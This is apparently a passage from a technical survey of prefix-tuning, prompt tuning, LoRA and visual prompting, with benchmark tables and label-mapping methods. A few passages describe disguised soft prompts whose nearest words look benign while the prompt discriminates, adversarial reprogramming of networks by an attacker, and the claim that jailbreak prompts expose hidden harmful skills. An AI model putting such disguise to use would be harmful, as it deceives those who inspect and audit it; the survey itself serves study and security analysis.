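GPT-2, BERT and T5 are transformers, networks whose layers use an operation called attention to pass information between tokens. In each layer, every token has three vectors, called its query, key and value. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the corresponding values.

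A prompt influences later text because later tokens attend to it. For example, Li and Liang note that "Barack" makes "Obama" a much more probable next word. They looked for a context that would steer a model through a whole task in the same way. Written instructions failed on GPT-2 and on BART, a model that reads a text and then writes a new one. They therefore learned the prompt's keys and values directly instead of searching for words.

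If the prefix has five positions, every layer of the frozen model has five extra keys and five extra values, which are the same for all inputs. The medium-sized GPT-2 has 24 layers, and its keys and values have 1,024 numbers each. One position therefore takes 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 learned parameters, and five take 245,760, which is less than 0.1% of the model's 345 million weights. Five vectors added only at the input would have 5,120 parameters.

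Training uses the same loss as fine-tuning, the sum of −log p over the tokens of the correct answer, but updates only the prefix. Training the prefix directly was unstable and gave slightly worse results, so Li and Liang instead trained a smaller vector for each position, together with a network that expands it into all the keys and values. After training, they kept the resulting prefix and discarded the network.

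In *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) consider this reparameterization a key reason why prefix-tuning can match fine-tuning. It gives the prefix's keys and values a shared structure, which they show reduces the number of examples needed to estimate both.

With few training examples, starting the prefix from random values gave poor and erratic results. Li and Liang did much better by starting from the activations that the model computes for real words. Task-related words such as "summarization" worked slightly better than unrelated words such as "elephant" or "divide", but even the unrelated words beat random values.

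### Descriptions of tables and summaries of news

Li and Liang tested prefix-tuning by having GPT-2 describe tables in sentences. For example, GPT-2 should turn "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" into something like "Starbucks serves coffee." The E2E dataset covers restaurants, WebNLG covers 14 kinds of subject, five of which appear only in the test data, and DART draws on tables from Wikipedia. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the model's wording matches human descriptions.

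| Model and method | Share of values trained | E2E | WebNLG, familiar subjects | WebNLG, new subjects | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuning | 100% | 68.2 | 64.2 | 27.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-2 Medium, adapters | 3% | 68.9 | 60.4 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| GPT-2 Medium, adapters | 0.1% | 66.3 | 54.5 | 45.1 | 42.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium, prefix | 0.1% | 69.7 | 62.9 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning | 100% | 68.5 | 65.3 | 43.1 | 47.0 |
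| GPT-2 Large, prefix | 0.1% | 70.3 | 63.4 | 47.7 | 46.7 |

Prefix-tuning clearly beat adapters of the same size and roughly matched fine-tuning. Its most striking result was a lead of almost 18 points over fine-tuning on new subjects, but this shrank to under five points on the larger model. The larger adapters did better than the prefix on those subjects, so the benefit probably comes from keeping the original weights unchanged rather than from anything specific to prefixes. Li and Liang treat the reason for the benefit as an open question.

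Prefix-tuning scored below fine-tuning at summarising news articles. On XSUM, a collection of BBC articles with summaries of about 23 words, fine-tuned BART scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with human text. A prefix with 2% as many values as the model scored 36.05, and one with 0.1% scored 35.05. Li and Liang point out that XSUM has more training examples and much longer inputs than the table datasets, and that summarising requires picking out the important content. When they trained on news articles and tested on sports articles, the prefix scored higher, with 31.51 against 30.26 for fine-tuning.

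With only 50 to 500 training examples, prefix-tuning also beat fine-tuning by an average of 2.9 BLEU points at describing tables in text, though the gap narrowed as the number of examples increased. In one example, a coffee shop's customer rating was listed as "average". Models fine-tuned on 100 and 200 examples wrote that the rating was low, while the prefix-tuned models reported it correctly.

Li and Liang also tried learning only the vectors at the input. The score on E2E fell from 69.7 to 62.2 with ten vectors, and to 48.1 with one. They concluded that the input layer alone gives too little control.

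### Prompt tuning

Lester and colleagues nevertheless trained only the input layer. They used T5, a family of models in which one half of the network processes the input text and the other half generates the answer. Prompt tuning places p learned vectors in front of the text's n embeddings, and the frozen model processes all p + n vectors as if they were token embeddings. For classification, the model generates the label's name as text, so the output map needs no training.

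The largest model, T5-XXL, has embeddings of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of five vectors has

5 × 4,096 = 20,480

learned values, about one for every 540,000 of the model's 11 billion weights. At four bytes per value, the prompt takes up about 80 kilobytes, while a fine-tuned copy of the model takes up more than 40 gigabytes.

Lester and colleagues compared three ways to initialise the prompt vectors: drawing random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, copying the embeddings of common tokens, and copying the embeddings of the task's labels, with common tokens filling any remaining places. Initialising from labels worked best on the smaller models, but the choice made no difference on T5-XXL.

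### Closing the gap with fine-tuning

SuperGLUE is a set of eight language tests designed to be harder than GLUE. GPT-3 had scored 71.8 on it using a written prompt with a few examples, while a fine-tuned T5 model with a sixteenth as many weights had scored 89.3. Lester and colleagues wanted to close this gap without changing the model. They trained a separate prompt for each task, with a standard length of 100 vectors.

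| T5 model | Weights | Values in a 100-vector prompt | Weights per learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 77 million | 51,200 | 1,500 |
| Base | 248 million | 76,800 | 3,200 |
| Large | 783 million | 102,400 | 7,600 |
| XL | 2.8 billion | 204,800 | 13,900 |
| XXL | 11.1 billion | 409,600 | 27,200 |

Prompt tuning trailed fine-tuning on smaller models, but the gap narrowed as model size increased and disappeared on T5-XXL, even though the prompt made up a shrinking share of the total parameters. Over five training runs, prompts for T5-XXL averaged 90.5 on SuperGLUE's development data, and a majority vote of the five prompts scored 91.3.

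Prompt-tuned T5-Small also matched a version of GPT-3 more than 16 times its size, and prompt-tuned T5-Large beat the full GPT-3, which is over 220 times larger. These comparisons give prompt tuning an advantage because GPT-3 was given only a few examples per task, while the prompts were trained on complete training sets, one with about 100,000 examples.

The comparison with fine-tuning is fairer because Lester and colleagues spent similar effort on both methods, with 40 trial runs to find good settings for prompt tuning and 37 for fine-tuning. But they used the same development data to decide when to stop training the prompts and to report the scores, which inflates the scores somewhat. Some of the tests are also very small, such as CB, which has 56 development examples, so one answer changes the accuracy by almost two points. The two methods scored about the same on T5-XXL, but small differences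 between them mean little.

### One vector and the wrong kind of pretraining

On most of the T5 models, a single vector was far too little, and results improved a lot as the prompt grew to about 20 vectors. On T5-XXL, one vector of 4,096 numbers already gave strong results. A one-vector prompt was also quicker to train. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it took 21 minutes to get close to its final score, while a 100-vector prompt took almost four hours.

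A single learned vector can make a language model produce more different outputs than a single token can. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied one learned vector instead, they found 46,812 different sequences of ten tokens, without exhausting the possibilities.

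The frozen model's pretraining also matters. T5 was trained to fill gaps in text. In "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", for example, markers might replace "for inviting" and "last", and the model must output each marker followed by the words it replaced. T5's outputs during pretraining therefore always began with a marker. Fine-tuning easily changes this, but Lester and colleagues suspected that a prompt could not.

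As predicted, the mid-sized models (Base, Large and XL) did worse than Small without further preparation. On many tasks they never learned to write a valid label, and so scored 0%. Most often they copied part of the input or wrote nothing. Repeated runs gave similar results, so chance doesn't explain the failures. Adding a marker to the front of the correct answers barely helped. WARP can't fail in this way, because its output layer always picks one of the classes.

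Lester and colleagues solved the problem by training T5 to continue ordinary text for up to 100,000 more steps, a tenth of the number in its original training. They had to do this only once per model and could then use the adapted model, frozen, for every task. The main results all use these adapted models, though T5-XXL worked well even without the extra training.

Model size may explain why Li and Liang found learned input vectors inadequate. Their ablation used a model with 345 million weights, and Lester and colleagues also saw weak results at that scale. But the tasks also differed. Most SuperGLUE answers are a word or two, while GPT-2 had to write whole sentences, so the success on T5-XXL doesn't show that input vectors are enough for long texts.

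### New kinds of text

Training a prompt for a frozen model can't overwrite the model's general knowledge of language with quirks of the training data. Lester and colleagues therefore expected prompt tuning to work better than fine-tuning on unfamiliar kinds of text. They used both methods to train models to answer questions about Wikipedia articles, then tested the resulting models on six other collections. On questions about textbooks, prompt tuning scored 66.8 and fine-tuning 54.3. On the other five collections, the differences ranged from 1.2 points in favour of prompt tuning to 1.8 against it, and averaged almost zero.

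In a second test, they trained the models to recognise whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing, then tested them on pairs of sentences from the news. Prompt tuning was ahead, 76.3% to 73.1%. When the two datasets were swapped, the methods were almost equal. Together with Li and Liang's results on new subjects, this suggests that freezing the weights sometimes helps a lot and rarely hurts much, but isn't a dependable advantage.

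### What a prefix can do to attention

A prefix that matches fine-tuning on SuperGLUE can't necessarily do everything fine-tuning can. Petrov and colleagues worked out what a prefix changes inside a single attention layer. Suppose a token gives 75% of its attention to one word and 25% to another. If a prefix vector takes half of that attention, the two words get 37.5% and 12.5%. The ratio stays three to one whatever the prefix vector is.

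In general, let α be the share of a token's attention that goes to a one-vector prefix, t the layer's original output for that token, and v the value of the prefix vector. The new output is

(1 − α) · t + α · v

The prefix pulls every output towards the same point v, and the text affects only how strongly. A longer prefix mixes several such points, but in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the mixture hardly changed from one input to another. Elsayed and colleagues' picture frame had a similar limitation, since in the first layer it could change only the neurons' biases.

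Fine-tuning can change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention pattern. To show how this differs from prefix-tuning, Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. After fine-tuning, it sorted them in descending order with 85% accuracy. With a one-vector prefix instead, its accuracy was 0%, because it still attended to the smallest digits first.

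They then trained a model on four tasks at once: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit, and adding two. Without a prefix, the model could not tell which task to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix, which only had to select a skill the model already had, raised accuracy on any chosen task to between 90% and 98%.

Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks reached 93% accuracy on a new task, sorting the digits and then adding one. But it reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurs. In deeper models like this one, a prefix does affect the attention patterns of later layers because it changes their inputs, but Petrov and colleagues show that these changes are more restricted than the ones fine-tuning can make.

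*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* argues that if a prompt can only bring out skills a model already has, then a prompt that makes a chat model misbehave shows that safety training has hidden the harmful skill without removing it. This is plausible, but the paper's experiments used small models and simple tasks, and it leaves open how far these limits on prompting apply to large language models. Its abstract originally called prompting and prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than fine-tuning, but an April 2024 revision changed this to "potentially less expressive".

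### A model that can do anything with the right prefix

By then, Petrov, Torr and Bibi had published a result that seems to contradict their first. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) proved that a single attention head, one unit of an attention layer, can approximate any continuous function if it has the right prefix. A deeper transformer can do the same for functions that turn one sequence into another.

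The two results are compatible because they concern different models. The limits apply to whatever model one already has, while the 2024 proof uses a model whose weights the researchers chose to make prefixes as powerful as possible. The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training on ordinary text produces one.

The construction also respects the limit on attention, since the prefix doesn't change how the text's tokens attend to one another. The prefix works somewhat like a lookup table, in which the keys of the prefix vectors mark different possible inputs and their values hold the corresponding outputs. An input attends mostly to the entries closest to it, so it retrieves roughly the right answer. Petrov (2025) notes in his thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, that the model can stay the same size however precise the answer has to be, but greater precision requires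 a longer prefix. In practice, this isn't much help to someone who wants to learn a task from examples because, as the 2023 paper points out, a person who already had a table of the right responses wouldn't need a learning algorithm.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* proves that some transformer can approximate any function from a broad class when given a suitable soft prompt at the input. It also proves that, for a given single layer, there are datasets it cannot memorise with any prompt, however long. *Ask, and it shall be given* goes further and proves that one finite transformer can carry out any computation, given the right prompt. Petrov's thesis extends universal approximation to recurrent networks using a compiler that turns programs into network weights.

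Elsayed and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that crafted inputs might make a recurrent network run an attacker's programs. These proofs show that networks can be extremely programmable through their inputs. They do not establish whether this is true of networks trained for ordinary purposes, which are the ones an attacker would face.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* reaches a conclusion closer to the 2023 paper's, but with a different argument. It treats a pretrained model as a predictor that starts with probabilities for the tasks it may be given and updates them as it processes its input. In this view, an ideal prompt provides evidence about the current task. If no such evidence could produce the right predictions, only changing the weights will help.

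### LoRA and plain instructions

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is the main alternative to soft prompts for adapting a model without retraining all its weights. It keeps the original weights but adds a learned correction to some of the weight matrices, so unlike a prompt, it changes the function that the network computes. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the smallest such correction (rank 1) takes 2,000 learned values instead of a million.

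Petrov and colleagues compared prefix-tuning and LoRA on the counting task with a four-layer model. A 12-vector prefix had 0% accuracy, while a rank-1 LoRA correction with the same number of learned values reached 92%, so a shortage of learned values doesn't explain the prefix's failure. The result favours LoRA for tasks that need a new skill, but it doesn't show which method is better on a large model that already has most of the skills a user wants.

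In 2021, plain instructions worked poorly compared with soft prompts. GPT-2 and BART couldn't follow them, and Lester and colleagues report that GPT-3's written prompts did far worse on their T5 models than on GPT-3 models of similar size. Chat models have changed this. Petrov writes that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many researchers stopped building datasets and models for individual tasks and looked for ways to get chatbots to do the work. Prompting a commercial chatbot takes an instruction and some credit, but no training data or graphics processors of one's own.

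The large lead that soft prompts had over written ones in 2021 may thus be much smaller on current models. A soft prompt can still be trained on thousands of labelled examples, which don't always fit into a written prompt. But services that accept only text can't take soft prompts, so their use is mostly limited to providers and people who run models themselves.

### Prompts that look like other tasks

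Soft prompts are also hard to interpret. Lester and colleagues looked up the tokens closest to each learned vector and found some patterns. The neighbours of one vector were all forms of "technology", and those of another included "entirely", "completely" and "totally". When labels were used as starting values for the vectors, they often remained among the neighbours. For BoolQ, where about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science, "science" and "engineering" came up frequently. But the neighbours made little sense when read as a sequence.

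The tokens nearest to a prompt can be misleading even when they make perfect sense. For example, Khashabi and colleagues disguised film-review prompts by penalising their distance from a chosen text. They did the same for four other classification tasks, using GPT-2 Large. In the table, an overlap of 100 means that the tokens nearest to the prompt reproduce the chosen text exactly.

| Task | Accuracy without the penalty (%) | Accuracy with the penalty (%) | Overlap with the chosen text |
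|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer wanted | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

Prompts whose nearest tokens looked like correct descriptions of their tasks were no more accurate than prompts whose nearest tokens looked like irrelevant text. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt rated film reviews, and its nearest tokens looked like a line of computer code.

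This is possible because every token is the nearest neighbour of infinitely many vectors, and a deep network can produce very different outputs for vectors that are close together. Larger models lost less accuracy when the prompt was disguised. On film reviews, the smallest GPT-2 lost 1.2% of its accuracy and the largest lost 0.2%. Very short prompts were harder to disguise, and with four tokens the overlap stayed below 60.

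Every search started from the embeddings of the chosen text, and the penalty kept the prompt close to them. The experiment therefore shows that a soft prompt is easy to disguise, but not that prompts trained in the usual way will look like instructions for a different task. The possibility of disguise matters more for security. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company selling a soft prompt for ranking job applicants whose nearest words describe a fair procedure, but which discriminates against a minority group. Customers who tested it on a few résumés could easily miss the discrimination if none of the résumés came from that group.

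Providers could face the same problem with prefixes from customers. Petrov and colleagues mention calls for commercial language-model services to accept such prefixes. A provider that did so couldn't tell what a prefix does by looking up the nearest words, and would have to run it and examine the outputs.

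## 2022–2026: Visual prompting

The term "visual prompting" covers two methods, both published in March 2022. In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) learned a pattern of pixels and added it to every image. In *Visual Prompt Tuning*, Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022) learned vectors and inserted them among an image's tokens inside a transformer. The pixel pattern resembles the 2018 program, while the vectors resemble prompt tuning and prefix-tuning.

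### A frame of pixels

Bahng and colleagues scale every image to 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of their networks, and add the same learned frame v, so the network receives x + v. Elsayed and colleagues had placed a small image inside an empty border. Here the frame lies over the picture itself and alters its outer 30 pixels on each side, so the new images don't have to be smaller than the old ones. With three colour values per pixel, the frame has

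2 × 3 × 30 × (224 + 224 − 2 × 30) = 69,840

learned values. Gradient descent raises the probability of the correct label over 1,000 passes through the training data. On satellite photographs, this frame did better than square patches or frames of other widths, though even a single learned pixel raised accuracy by 3 points.

Bahng and colleagues arrived at the same procedure as adversarial reprogramming by way of language prompting, and they overlooked the earlier method in the first version of their paper. Seong Joon Oh and several Twitter users pointed out the connection. Bahng and colleagues thank them in the change log of the second version and write that visual prompting for vision models is "essentially the same as adversarial reprogramming". They also removed their claims to a new method and presented the paper as a test of whether the existing one is practical for large models.

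They compared the frame with fine-tuning and with a linear probe on the frozen model's internal activations. The table shows average accuracy on twelve image datasets. For the three ordinary classifiers, they assigned the labels arbitrarily, as in 2018.

| Frozen model | Learned frame (%) | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 25.7 | 72.5 | 84.3 |
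| BiT-M, trained on a larger ImageNet | 32.6 | 72.6 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt, trained on Instagram photographs | 32.4 | 71.7 | 83.2 |
| CLIP | 78.2 | 83.1 | 86.9 |

With the frame, the ordinary classifiers scored 39 to 47 points lower than with a linear probe. CLIP, which matches images to text, scored only five points lower, which Bahng and colleagues call competitive. But the frame beat the probe on just three datasets: satellite images, house numbers and a test of counting objects. On the other nine, the probe led by 11 points on average.

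The frame also doesn't reduce the number of learned values when there are few classes. CLIP represents an image by 512 numbers, so a linear layer for ten classes needs only 5,130 values. The frame's practical advantage is that, once learned, it can be used without access to the model's internals. For example, Bahng and colleagues imagine a pedestrian wearing a learned pattern that makes cars' vision systems notice them more easily.

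### Why CLIP responds better

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify an image, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "This is a photo of a river". If s_c is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the sentence for class c, the probability of that class is

exp(s_c / τ) / Σ exp(s_k / τ)

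where the sum runs over all classes k and τ is a fixed number called the temperature. When τ is 0.01, similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 give the better match a probability of 99.3%. A frame that moves the image's vector only slightly can therefore change the answer.

The sentences serve as the output map. With CLIP, an image of a river only has to look like a river to the network, whereas an arbitrary mapping may require the frame to make it look like a tench. Bahng and colleagues tested how much this matters with an ImageNet classifier and a small set of cat and dog images. When "dog" stood for dogs and "cat" for cats, the classifier with a learned frame labeled every image correctly. When they swapped the two labels and trained a new frame, accuracy was 62.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The frame could barely overcome what the network had learned about cats and dogs. Handwritten digits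 have no natural counterparts in ImageNet, which may be why Elsayed and colleagues did well with an arbitrary mapping.

The amount of training data doesn't explain CLIP's advantage, since the Instagram model was trained on 3.5 billion photographs and CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs. The type of network may explain part of it. The CLIP model in the table is a transformer and the others are convolutional, and in another test, convolutional versions of CLIP did worse than transformer versions.

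The frame helped most where CLIP alone did badly. On house numbers, it raised accuracy from 5.1% with written prompts alone to 88.4%. On food and pets, which CLIP already classified well, it lowered accuracy by about a percentage point. Bahng and colleagues found larger gains on datasets that were less like ImageNet and on datasets whose images were more like one another. *When Does Visual Prompting Outperform Linear Probing for Vision-Language Models?* (Tsao, Hsiung and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that visual prompting can help a lot on data unlike the model's training data, though linear probing is sometimes the best choice. The paper's score for predicting the better method is right up to 91% of the time and can be computed in as little as a hundredth of the time full training takes.

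A frame did not always cope well with new conditions, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. It reached 89.8% accuracy on tissue samples from new hospitals, compared with 84.9% for the probe and 83.3% for fine-tuning. But it scored 51.7% on animal photographs from new camera sites, where the probe scored 66.7%.

### Vectors among the patches

Jia and colleagues' visual prompt tuning (VPT) works only on transformers. A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a vector and adds one more, the classification token, whose final state goes to the output layer. VPT-Shallow inserts p learned vectors beside the patch vectors before the first layer, as Lester and colleagues' prompt tuning does. VPT-Deep inserts a new set before every layer and discards what the previous layer computed at those positions, which makes it more like prefix-tuning.

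Most of the experiments use ViT-Base, which has 12 layers, 86 million weights and vectors of 768 numbers. Fifty learned vectors take

50 × 768 = 38,400

values in the shallow version and twelve times as many, 460,800, in the deep one. VPT also trains a linear output layer for each task. With 100 classes, this layer has 76,900 values, twice as many as the shallow prompt. The fair baseline is therefore the same output layer without a prompt, which the table lists as the linear probe. "Specialised" tasks use medical or satellite images, and "structured" tasks ask about geometry or the number of objects.

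| Method | Fine-grained species and cars, 5 tasks (%) | Natural photographs, 7 tasks (%) | Specialised, 4 tasks (%) | Structured, 8 tasks (%) | Storage for all 24 tasks, in models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.32 | 68.93 | 77.16 | 26.84 | 1.02 |
| Adapters | 85.66 | 70.39 | 77.11 | 33.43 | 1.23 |
| VPT-Shallow | 84.62 | 76.81 | 79.66 | 46.98 | 1.04 |
| VPT-Deep | 89.11 | 78.48 | 82.43 | 54.98 | 1.18 |
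| Fine-tuning | 88.54 | 75.88 | 83.36 | 47.64 | 24.02 |

The deep vectors raise accuracy 5 to 28 points above the linear probe's, so the output layer alone can't explain VPT's success. VPT-Deep also beat fine-tuning on 20 of the 24 tasks, whereas Lester and colleagues' prompts had only matched fine-tuning, and only on the largest T5 model. The small training sets probably help VPT-Deep, since 19 of the tasks have just 1,000 examples each, too few to adjust 86 million weights reliably. But on the fine-grained tasks, VPT-Deep kept its lead over fine-tuning as Jia and colleagues increased the share of training data from 10% to 80%.

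Later papers identify several weaknesses in VPT. *Do We Really Need a Large Number of Visual Prompts?* (2023) points out that extra tokens require extra computation. ViT-Base cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 patches and adds a class token, so fifty prompt vectors raise the number of tokens from 197 to 247 and the number of token pairs that attention compares by 57%. According to *Revisiting the Power of Prompt for Visual Tuning* (2024), results also depend heavily on the number of prompt vectors and how they are initialised. *Visual Variational Autoencoder Prompt Tuning* (2025) criticises VPT for using the same prompt for every image in a dataset.

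Like soft prompts, VPT needs more access to the model than a frame does, since a customer can't send vectors to a service that accepts only images.

### Four ways to map labels

Ordinary classifiers still need a label mapping, and much of the later work on pixel prompts is about choosing a better one. Suppose a frozen ImageNet classifier receives ten photographs each of automobiles, trucks and dogs, and makes the following top predictions.

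| True class | "Moving van" | "Sports car" | "Chihuahua" | "Basenji" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

Random mapping ignores these counts. It might pair automobile with "Chihuahua", truck with "sports car" and dog with "moving van". Only one of the 30 top answers would then be right, and the learned pixels would have to correct the rest. Elsayed and colleagues used arbitrary assignments of this type, as did Bahng and colleagues.

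Frequency-based mapping, which Tsai and colleagues used, counts the model's answers before training and pairs the classes starting with the largest counts. Truck gets "moving van". That is also the most common answer for automobile, but it is already taken, so automobile gets "sports car". Dog gets "Chihuahua". With this mapping, 19 of the 30 top answers are right before the program is trained.

However, the counts change as training changes the frame. In *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that a mapping chosen before training no longer suited the model's answers afterwards. Their method, ILM-VP, recounts the answers and updates the mapping after every pass through the data. For example, if the model labels seven dog images "basenji" and three "Chihuahua" with the new frame, ILM-VP remaps "dog" to "basenji" and trains the frame for that label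 in the next pass.

All three methods give each new class a single old label. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, object that this wastes information. Several breeds can indicate a dog, and automobile loses its best label only because truck took it first. Their method, BLM, gives a weight to every pair of old and new classes. It divides each count by its column total, which estimates the probability of the new class given the old label. Of 15 "moving van" answers, for example, 6 were automobiles, so the estimate is 0.4. BLM then scales the weights so that they add up to one for each new class. (A small constant prevents division by zero for labels that never occur.)

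| Method | Automobile | Truck | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | "Chihuahua" | "sports car" | "moving van" |
| Frequency-based | "sports car" | "moving van" | "Chihuahua" |
| Iterative, after the recount | "sports car" | "moving van" | "basenji" |
| Bayesian | ⅓ "moving van", ⅔ "sports car" | ¾ "moving van", ¼ "sports car" | ½ "Chihuahua", ½ "basenji" |

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a dog a score of 6 for "basenji", 4 for "moving van", 1 for "Chihuahua" and 0 for "sports car". The frequency-based mapping does not use the "basenji" score, so it outputs truck. The Bayesian mapping gives dog ½ × 1 + ½ × 6 = 3.5, truck ¾ × 4 = 3 and automobile ⅓ × 4 = 1.3, so it outputs dog. BLM also recalculates its weights during training. A variant, BLM+, uses the probabilities of the model's top few predictions instead of only the top one.

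### Gains on thirteen tasks

Chen and colleagues compared the first three mappings on 13 tasks. The table shows accuracies for ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

| Task | Random (%) | Frequency-based (%) | ILM-VP (%) | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 11.0 | 20.0 | 27.9 | 88.0 | 97.1 |
| DTD (textures) | 16.3 | 32.4 | 35.3 | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| UCF101 (actions) | 6.6 | 18.9 | 23.9 | 63.2 | 73.0 |
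| Food101 | 3.8 | 12.8 | 14.8 | 50.6 | 75.4 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 46.1 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 77.4 | 98.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 82.4 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 93.8 | 98.8 |
| OxfordPets | 9.3 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| StanfordCars | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 33.8 | 81.0 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 1.0 | 10.4 | 13.0 | 46.1 | 53.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.0 | 65.7 | 65.5 | 85.9 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.9 | 18.1 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 82.5 |
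| SVHN (house numbers) | 73.5 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 65.0 | 96.5 |
| ABIDE (autism scans) | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 65.4 | 60.6 |

ILM-VP improved on frequency-based mapping in 12 of the 13 tasks, by an average of 3.5 points. On two larger classifiers, the average gains were 1.8 and 2.3 points. Switching from random to frequency-based mapping gave a larger gain, about 9 points. Nearly half of that came from the pets task, where ImageNet already has classes for many of the breeds.

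All three mappings remain far below the linear probe except on house numbers and autism scans. The rare apparent win over fine-tuning on autism scans is not reliable, because fine-tuning beat ILM-VP by about six points on the two larger classifiers, and the standard deviations on this small dataset are between two and four points. Chen and colleagues found that enlarging small images before framing them somewhat improved accuracy on CIFAR, traffic signs and house numbers, but they left this step out to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

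ILM-VP's mappings are also easier to understand. The method matched the spear thistle to ImageNet's "cardoon", another thistle-like plant, and the marigold to "orange", which has a similar colour and shape.

*You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) compiles published averages for ResNet-18 with a learned frame on the same tasks, excluding the autism scans. The average is 27.2% with random mapping, 37.2% with frequency-based mapping, 40.6% with iterative mapping, 45.3% with BLM and 46.7% with BLM+. The model and type of frame are the same in each case, so the better mappings account for the gain of nearly 20 points.

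### Sentences and several patterns for CLIP

The sentences used with CLIP can also be improved. Chen and colleagues' mapping algorithm chose from 81 sentence templates while training the frame. For flowers, its choices included "a close-up photo of a", and accuracy rose from 70.0% to 83.7%. In Bahng and colleagues' experiment, adding the frame to a fixed template had raised accuracy on flowers by only 8.4 points.

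A later method, AttrVR, describes each class in several sentences about its attributes. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* that one pattern can't suit all these sentences. Artichokes and globe thistles, for example, are both large, round and spiky. Images of them match descriptions of shape best, so training favours shape, even though stems, leaves and petal colour distinguish the two flowers better.

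The method, decoupled visual prompts (DVP), sorts the descriptions into groups and learns a separate pattern for each group. Either a language model names the aspects to describe, such as shape or colour, or a clustering algorithm groups existing descriptions by their text vectors. DVP then weights each description by counting how often it is among the closest matches for training images of its class, much as BLM counts labels.

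With 16 training images per class, DVP averaged 71.4% over eleven datasets and four versions of CLIP. AttrVR, with one pattern, reached 70.0%, and a learned frame without the attribute descriptions reached 66.5%. Adding descriptions helped more than adding patterns and weights. DVP is slower to use because the image encoder must process each picture once per pattern.

### Leaving the pixels untrained

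Li, Ansari and colleagues asked whether the pixels need long training. Their method, YORO, leaves the pattern at its starting value and runs the labelled images through the frozen model once. It builds its mapping from all 1,000 ImageNet scores for each image, whereas frequency-based mapping and BLM use only the model's top answer.

The calculation is a form of linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from 1936. For each new class c, YORO computes μ_c, the average list of scores for its training images. It also computes one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much each score varies within a class and which scores rise and fall together. A new image with scores z then gets the class with the highest value of

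z · Σ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_c · Σ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

where π_c is the share of training images in class c. If the classes were equally common and all scores varied equally and independently, this rule would pick the class with the nearest average. Σ⁻¹ adjusts for scores that vary widely within a class and tell the classes apart less well. YORO needs only running totals for all this, so one pass is enough. When there are few images, the estimate of Σ is unreliable, and YORO blends it with a simpler matrix that treats all scores alike.

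The next table compares methods on ResNet-18, with the pattern covering the whole image. The learned linear layer method uses gradient descent to train the output map together with the pixels. YORO-FP starts from YORO's solution, trains the pixels for up to 20 passes, and keeps whichever version does best on validation images.

| Output map | Training of the pixels | CIFAR-100 (%) | Cars (%) | Traffic signs (%) | House numbers (%) | Average of 12 tasks (%) |
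|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 200 passes | 33.8 | 3.4 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 43.2 |
| BLM+ | 200 passes | 41.6 | 7.4 | 82.0 | 78.8 | 50.7 |
| Learned linear layer | 200 passes | 39.9 | 30.7 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 60.8 |
| YORO | none | 64.8 | 37.8 | 75.9 | 60.6 | 69.1 |
| YORO-FP | up to 20 passes | 64.8 | 38.6 | 84.5 | 84.7 | 71.9 |

YORO beats BLM+ by 18.4 points without training any pixels. Li, Ansari and colleagues also report leads of 21.9 and 24.4 points with learned frames, but they enlarged small images in those tests and the earlier methods didn't, so 18.4 is the fairer figure.

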